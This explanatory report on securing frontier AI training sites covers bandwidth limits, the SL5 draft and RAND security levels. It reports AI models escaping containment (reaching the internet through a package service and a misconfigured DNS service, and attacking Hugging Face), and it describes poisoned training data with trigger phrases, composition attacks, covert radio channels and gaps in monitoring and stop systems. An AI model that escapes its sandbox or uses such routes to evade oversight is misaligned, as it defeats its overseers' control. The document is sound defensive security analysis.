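Anything too large for the enclave's network limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. A courier who carries 2 terabytes on a two-hour trip moves data at an average of 2.2 gigabits per second, more than 2,000 times as fast as a 1-megabit-per-second link. The rules for removable media therefore matter as much as the network limit. The CIA unit that lost its hacking tools to Joshua Schulte had no effective controls on removable media, and a network cap would not have made up for that.

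### Training across several sites

Developers may want to split a training run among several sites because one site can't get enough electricity or chips. In a common method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites regularly combine their updates. An uncompressed update has about one number for every parameter, so it can be as large as the weights. Under a limit of 1 megabit per second, sending one update from a 2-terabyte model would take 185 days. Raising the limit enough to send these updates regularly would defeat its purpose, because the link would then be fast enough to steal the weights.

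Couriers could carry the updates instead. Developers don't have to combine updates after every step, but a day is a very long interval. If each site completed a training step every ten seconds (an illustrative figure), it would complete 8,640 steps between daily deliveries. The sites' copies of the model could drift far apart, and combining them might produce a worse model.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that distributed training may be infeasible under their rules. They mention one speculative exception, in which sites doing reinforcement learning (training a model by trial and error) exchange updates on physical media once a day. This might work better for reinforcement learning than for earlier stages of training, because much of the time is spent generating attempts, which each site can do on its own.

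The likely result is pressure to put a whole run in one place. That favors the largest campuses, such as those planned at Portsmouth and Paducah, and makes them more attractive targets for sabotage.

### What still gets out

A bandwidth cap that delays the theft of weights for months barely delays the theft of smaller secrets. A 256-bit encryption key crosses a 1-megabit-per-second link in about a quarter of a millisecond. Linwei Ding uploaded more than 1,000 files from Google, which would take a little over two hours on the same link if they averaged one megabyte each. A training method or a classified measurement might fit in a single message.

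An attacker may also be able to copy some of a model's abilities without its weights through distillation, which means collecting the model's answers and training another model to imitate them. A 1-megabit-per-second link can carry about 1.8 billion words a day, which is plenty of training material. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count a model's outputs among the assets to protect, and recommend capping the traffic and monitoring it for unusual patterns and hidden data.

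A network limit also does not stop someone from carrying a drive out in a pocket or committing sabotage. Corrupted training data, for example, could still enter through the staging area.

AI models may act as insiders. A model that does research or maintains software can have wide access and work faster than anyone can supervise. Thiergart and colleagues expect the defenses against such a model to overlap heavily with those against foreign states. A limit on outbound data works the same way whether a person or a model is copying the weights, but it still lets out enough data for a model to send messages.

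### What AI companies do now

When Anthropic introduced stronger protections for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it said it had begun limiting outbound traffic from the systems that hold its model weights. It hoped eventually to set the limits low enough that an intruder would find it very hard to get the weights out undetected. The announcement gave no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

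OpenAI has published more about containing models during training. In July 2026, one of its research models got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The model reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. An operator planning an air gap has to check such supporting services as carefully as the main connection.

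A second failure followed on September 20, during a training exercise that involved searching for information. An agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) exploited a badly configured DNS service, which translates website names into network addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), monitoring software detected the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that the agent ran for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1.

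In October, OpenAI announced that it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). The models now work with a stored copy of the web (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). They can still practice searching without sending queries to the outside internet.

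OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out the wider approach. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI isolates training in three layers: a sandbox restricts what the model can do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has its strongest models attack these barriers. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists what they found, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

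The offline rule covers only the research stage. Once a model passes a safety review, employees can use it in their daily work before its public release. The model can then reach the internet and OpenAI's source code and internal messages, and OpenAI relies more on the model's training and on monitoring. The SL5 draft, by contrast, would keep a protected model's internal work behind the air gap.

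OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also if the system itself fails. Researchers do not need to write a stop function into their own programs for this to work. 日本時事新聞 attributes the 35 seconds to servers temporarily storing their permission to run a model, a delay OpenAI is trying to eliminate. Stopping everything when the control system fails is the safer choice against a runaway model, but it may let a saboteur interrupt a lot of research at once.

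The system stops a model from producing output. It presumably would not stop a person copying weight files with ordinary software unless the operator also connected it to the network controls. Even then, most of the delay could come before anyone decides to intervene. If detection took 15 minutes, as it may have in September, and the network shut down 35 seconds later, a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second link would have copied about 1.2 terabytes. If the link were limited to 1 megabit per second, the thief would have copied 117 megabytes, less than 0.01% of a 2-terabyte model.

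## Fitting these controls to a frontier training run

A frontier training run exposes different assets at different times. Before the run starts, there are no new weights to steal, but someone could tamper with the chips or the training data. Near the end, a single checkpoint may be worth more than the building. The table shows how well the practices of classified sites suit each phase.

| Phase | Most exposed | Carries over | Needs adapting | Helps little |
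|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery of hardware | Integrity of the run | Inspections, serial-number checks and escorts | Tests of the accelerators' own security features | Limits on outgoing data |
| Data intake | Integrity, plus any classified inputs | A staging area and one-way transfer | Screening, because plain text can carry an attack | Clearances, because strangers wrote most of the data |
| Training | Weights, methods and availability | Guards, two-person rules and separate networks | Software approval, and protection of power and cooling | Locking everything away overnight |
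| Checkpoints | Weights | Encryption and two-person transport | Records of each copy | Handwritten registers |
| Evaluation | Weights and outputs, plus any classified test questions | Need-to-know | Isolation that a skilled model can't escape | Fences and locks, against the model itself |
| Release | Weights | Sending secrets only to sites approved to hold them | Approval of commercial data centers | The training site's air gap |

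### Delivery and data intake

A weapons laboratory and an AI developer can inspect new hardware in much the same way, but the developer has less choice of suppliers. The US government approves certain chip factories through its Trusted Foundry program, which private companies can use only for work on government contracts. Thiergart and colleagues suggest using the program for some components if the government cooperates. The program probably wouldn't cover the accelerators, most of which come from commercial factories in Taiwan.

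Controls on data intake need more adapting. When a classified network takes in a file, the main worry is malicious code, but for an AI developer, ordinary text can also be an attack. A spy could publish thousands of web pages that teach a model to write insecure code whenever it sees a certain phrase, and the developer might collect those pages as training data.

The SL5 draft requires people to review what the screening software flags. If the software flags one in 10,000 documents in a training set of 10 billion, reviewers would have a million documents to read. At one minute each, a team of 20 working eight-hour days would need about 104 working days, longer than many training runs. Thiergart and colleagues let developers review only a sample.

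They also want developers to record which version of the screening software checked each item, so that a better version can recheck it later. If the better version finds an attack after training, the developer has no simple way to delete what the model learned from that document.

### Training and checkpoints

Guards, two-person rules and separate networks work for a training hall much as they do for a classified computer room. Approved-software lists need more work. Accelerators in a weight enclave may run only signed code, but Thiergart and colleagues point out that an intruder could misuse it in what they call a composition attack. Suppose one approved operation rearranges a block of memory and another sends results to the server. Each is harmless in its normal place, but an intruder who controls the server might run them in an order that sends out the weights piece by piece.

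The chip's firmware could prevent this by enforcing an approved sequence of operations. Alternatively, developers could merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that the larger ones don't leak data, alone or in combination. Merging doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it can complicate the software. Whether either method is practical for training remains an open question in the draft. The enclave's outbound limit would at least slow such a theft.

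Checkpoints multiply the copies that need protection. Training software commonly saves about 14 bytes per parameter, because it stores the working numbers that guide the next adjustment as well as the weights. A finished model often needs only two bytes. For a model with one trillion parameters:

finished weights = 1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

one checkpoint = 1 trillion × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes

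If the developer kept every hourly checkpoint from a 90-day run, it would have 2,160 checkpoints totaling about 30 petabytes. A thief needs only the 2 terabytes of weights from one late checkpoint.

Classified offices often number each copy of a highly sensitive document and have every recipient sign for it. Nobody could do that by hand for files that are spread over hundreds of drives and may last only a day. The storage system has to record each copy and its recipient automatically, and someone other than the system's administrators should check those records.

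### Evaluation and release

A model is most likely to act like an insider during evaluation, because evaluators deliberately test what it can do at its worst. OpenAI's July 2026 breach of Hugging Face happened during cybersecurity evaluations run with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure, and nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models that have tools.

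Thiergart and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility that an advanced model could send messages by varying its hardware's radio emissions. Shielding would then help contain the model as well as prevent eavesdropping.

Evaluation also brings in new people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI companies to accept outside evaluators with employee-like access. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Embedded evaluators could notice weak security that managers would rather ignore, but each one is another insider to vet. If government evaluators bring classified questions about weapons, the room and computers they use would need accreditation even if the training hall did not.

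An office may send a Secret document only to a facility approved to hold Secret material. A similar rule would be very useful when a model is released. Commercial developers copy a released model to many data centers, and no general American rule requires those to be as secure as the training site. Once a copy is in a less secure data center, the training site's air gap no longer protects that model, though it still protects the next one.

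### Why running a model is easier to secure

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility purpose-built for inference (running trained models) and intended to reach SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts, uses data diodes to make some connections one-way, and gives each component as few features as possible. Engineers would use formal methods to prove mathematically that the critical components behave as specified.

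RAND recommends these centers for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and judges that engineers can build them today with proven technology. The centers require fixed software, limited connectivity and very restricted physical access, and RAND accepts that these limits will rule out many uses.

A training run would strain each of those limits:

| | Running a finished model | Training a new one |
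|---|---|---|
| Software | Can stay the same for months | Engineers change it often, and a change may invalidate a proof |
| Incoming data | The weights once, then short questions | Terabytes of text, images and other material |
| Outgoing data | Short answers | Measurements for researchers, and eventually the weights |
| People | Few, if spare equipment covers failures | Technicians and engineers who fix problems quickly |
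| Size | Can be a few racks for a small group of users | Tens of thousands of closely connected chips |

A government could train a model at an ordinary site and then run a copy in one of RAND's centers. This would protect the questions officials ask and make the copy hard to tamper with. It would do little to keep the weights secret, since a thief could take them from the training site. The center would do much more to protect weights that staff had fine-tuned there on classified data, if no other copy of those weights existed.

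### The SL5 draft as a whole

The SL5 draft is meant to cover training as well as use. Six people wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the task force as a project inside a nonprofit. The people thanked in the draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

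Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker in RAND's OC5 class, with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. They expect a developer close to automating its own AI research to get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. They can therefore propose a network with no outside connections, which would be useless to a company that mostly serves customers.

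Once preparations are complete, in 2028 or 2029, developers should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. According to a web edition from Thiergart and colleagues, version 0.1 contains 43 controls and leaves most ordinary security measures to later versions. A Top Secret clearance for a contractor takes about eight months on average, so to meet the six-month timeline, a developer that needed cleared staff would have to start the clearance process before deciding to switch.

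The dates may also be too late for the company the draft describes. Thiergart and colleagues cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 essay in which Amodei wrote that AI might autonomously build its successor within one or two years. By Amodei's estimate, a developer could need SL5 in 2027.

There is little sign of a major revision. A copy of the web edition from the SL5 Task Force (2026) gives an update date of June 4 but keeps the version number 0.1. The main open questions in the March text were therefore probably still open:

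- Is private vetting good enough, or does a developer need the government's help?
- Can anyone reliably detect harmful training data that a skilled attacker has prepared?
- Can encryption make a long-distance link safe against a hostile state?

Detection may be the hardest of these problems to work around, because every developer needs outside data to train a frontier model. The draft also does not resolve how to screen employees who are not US citizens, or who work in offices abroad, to an equivalent standard.

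RAND's SL3, which covers attacks by criminal gangs and lone insiders, is much easier to reach than SL5. The urgent steps in RAND's 2024 report would bring a developer close to it: keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems, cutting the number of people who can reach them, hardening the interfaces through which others use the model, and running an insider threat program. A developer can do these things in an existing building. Most of what the SL5 draft adds has to be built into the facility or the chips before they are finished.

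### Protecting the methods

A site could meet the weight standard and still lose its training methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 ways to steal or leak algorithmic insights and defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which match the same five classes of attacker. These levels apply in addition to protection for the weights, partly because stolen weights can reveal some of the methods used to train them.

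ISL1 and ISL2 consist of basic security and good industry practice. ISL3 adds formal rules for labeling sensitive information, an insider threat program, a segmented network and checks on suppliers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer could do all this and still look like a normal company.

ISL4 and ISL5 would change how researchers live and work. They include isolated facilities with shielding against emissions, vetting to government standards, and limits on travel and communication. Some of these measures may be impossible without government help. Securing methods probably conflicts with productivity more than securing weights does, because a developer can lock weights in an enclave while researchers work outside it, but the researchers know the methods.

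Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the levels but do not recommend one for any particular developer, so a government that wanted to require one in a lease would have to decide which attacker the tenant should withstand.

### What developers have reached

The leading developers are well short of SL5. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's level 3. The sources are anonymous, so the exact level is somewhat uncertain. If they are right, the companies can probably keep out most criminals but not a determined foreign state.

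In their 2026 publications, the companies write more about controlling models than about stopping spies, though the two overlap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists weight security among its "blocking interventions", along with sandboxing and code review, in an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models. The same protections should obstruct a human thief. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A site owner could ask for evidence on guards, administrators and outgoing data in the same document.

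Better models also make theft more dangerous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anyone who stole its weights could use it to break into another developer's systems. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also expects AI models to make attackers with fewer resources more capable, so RAND's figures for the people and money behind each class of attacker may become outdated.

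### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic decided in the fall of 2026 that its security was not good enough for its next model. Amodei writes that the company delayed pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to better secure the weights and improve the model's alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He adds that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the decision.

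This is unusual evidence that a leading developer will give up time for security. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders can't easily check how much the pause slowed Anthropic. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would use its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a sham pause.

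Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says Dario's essay is a step in the right direction but doesn't go far enough. Lifland argues that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. A short delay can still help security. If the new protections are ready in January, they will cover the whole run, whereas protections that arrive halfway through can't recover a checkpoint that somebody has already copied.

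A six-week delay is enough time to remove unnecessary accounts, tighten outbound limits or move copies of weights onto fewer systems, but not to build a shielded hall or design a new chip. It could plausibly help Anthropic reach SL3 or go somewhat beyond it, but the long preparations in the SL5 draft would have to start years before a run.

### Cost, delay and lost talent

The case against strict security is that it costs money, slows research and drives away good people. Consider a developer that leaves 100,000 accelerators idle for six weeks while it improves a site. At an illustrative $2 per accelerator-hour, that costs about $200 million. (Anthropic's delay presumably cost less in idle chips, because it applied only to pretraining the next model.) If a theft would cost the company $5 billion, the delay pays for itself when:

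reduction in the chance of theft > $200 million ÷ $5 billion = 4 percentage points

A developer at SL3 might well believe that six weeks of work would achieve this against criminals, but would find it harder to believe against an OC5 attacker, who may have other ways in. The calculation also depends on the size of the loss, which nobody knows well. A stolen model might be obsolete within a year, or it might help a rival build the next one.

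The company would also bear only part of the damage if thieves used the model to attack hospitals or power grids. If the total harm were $50 billion, reducing the chance of theft by just 0.4 percentage points would justify the delay for society, but not for the company. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that the security of frontier labs should be a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. The gap between private and public losses is a good reason to agree, at least about who should set the minimum level of security.

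The effect of these controls on hiring and retention is harder to estimate. The strictest rules would burden foreign researchers and anyone who dislikes reporting their travel, and a developer that loses its best people may fall behind even if nothing is stolen. The burden would be much greater for a developer that wanted ISL4 or ISL5 for its methods as well as strong protection for its weights.

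Strong protection of one route may also push attackers toward another. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Lohn (2026) described hacking as one of many tools China uses to acquire American technology, along with buying data and intercepting it in transit. A developer that spends its whole security budget on networks may therefore just make bribery more attractive.

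### Who should certify a site

Under the SL5 draft, a company's own security chief can certify its buildings. The practical argument for this is strong. Government inspectors are scarce, few understand AI clusters, and a developer may not want officials near its methods. A company can also inspect a change the day it happens, while an outside accreditor might take months.

The objection is that companies overseeing themselves have a conflict of interest. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, says that AI companies do oversee themselves and that outsiders usually step in only after something has gone wrong. It would have NIST, the national laboratories and other agencies set hazard levels for AI, with required safeguards for each, and would place independent examiners inside the companies. The examiners would be modeled on federal oversight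 of major financial institutions and nuclear power plants.

Some developers favor binding security rules more than some governments do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance* paper asks governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. Britain's government is relying on cooperation instead. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) offers to help companies develop good practice that could later inform formal standards, but says the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements.

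Government inspection can fail too, as the unlocked racks at the NSA showed. The inspector's power to stop a run and realistic tests of the defenses matter more than who employs the inspector. The NIST catalog already includes a control for exfiltration tests, in which testers try to get data out. At a shared site, an independent team could try, without warning the staff, to remove a dummy file the size of the model's weights, and the lease could forbid training until the site passes. A landlord would learn more from this test than from a signed checklist, and inspectors wouldn't need to see the developer's methods.

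### Does military work make a site safer?

Hosting military work can give a developer security resources that it can't get with money alone. With a classified contract, it can sponsor clearances for staff who need them for that work. It may also get access to Type 1 encryptors and the Trusted Foundry program. On a base, armed guards are already nearby, and the government has a stronger reason to pass on warnings about spies.

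Much of this applies only to work under the contract. Staff who work only on a commercial run still can't get clearances, and the commercial hall may have different guards, alarms and administrators.

The opposing argument is that military work attracts attackers. This probably matters less for theft than it seems, because a frontier developer is already an obvious target for the most capable states, and adding a weapons program might not attract many more of them. It would matter more for a university cluster that foreign intelligence services had previously ignored.

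Sabotage is different because, in a war, an enemy has a much better reason to bomb a data center that helps direct weapons than one that only serves companies. An attack would also stop a training run in the next hall. Under the law, a civilian building can become a target if its military use makes an effective contribution to the fighting and destroying it would offer a definite military advantage.

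A developer worried mainly about spies could therefore gain from sharing a site, as long as the lease extends the site's guards, vetting and inspections to the developer's hall. A developer worried mainly about losing months of training would do better with a separate campus, or at least separate buildings, power supplies and cooling.
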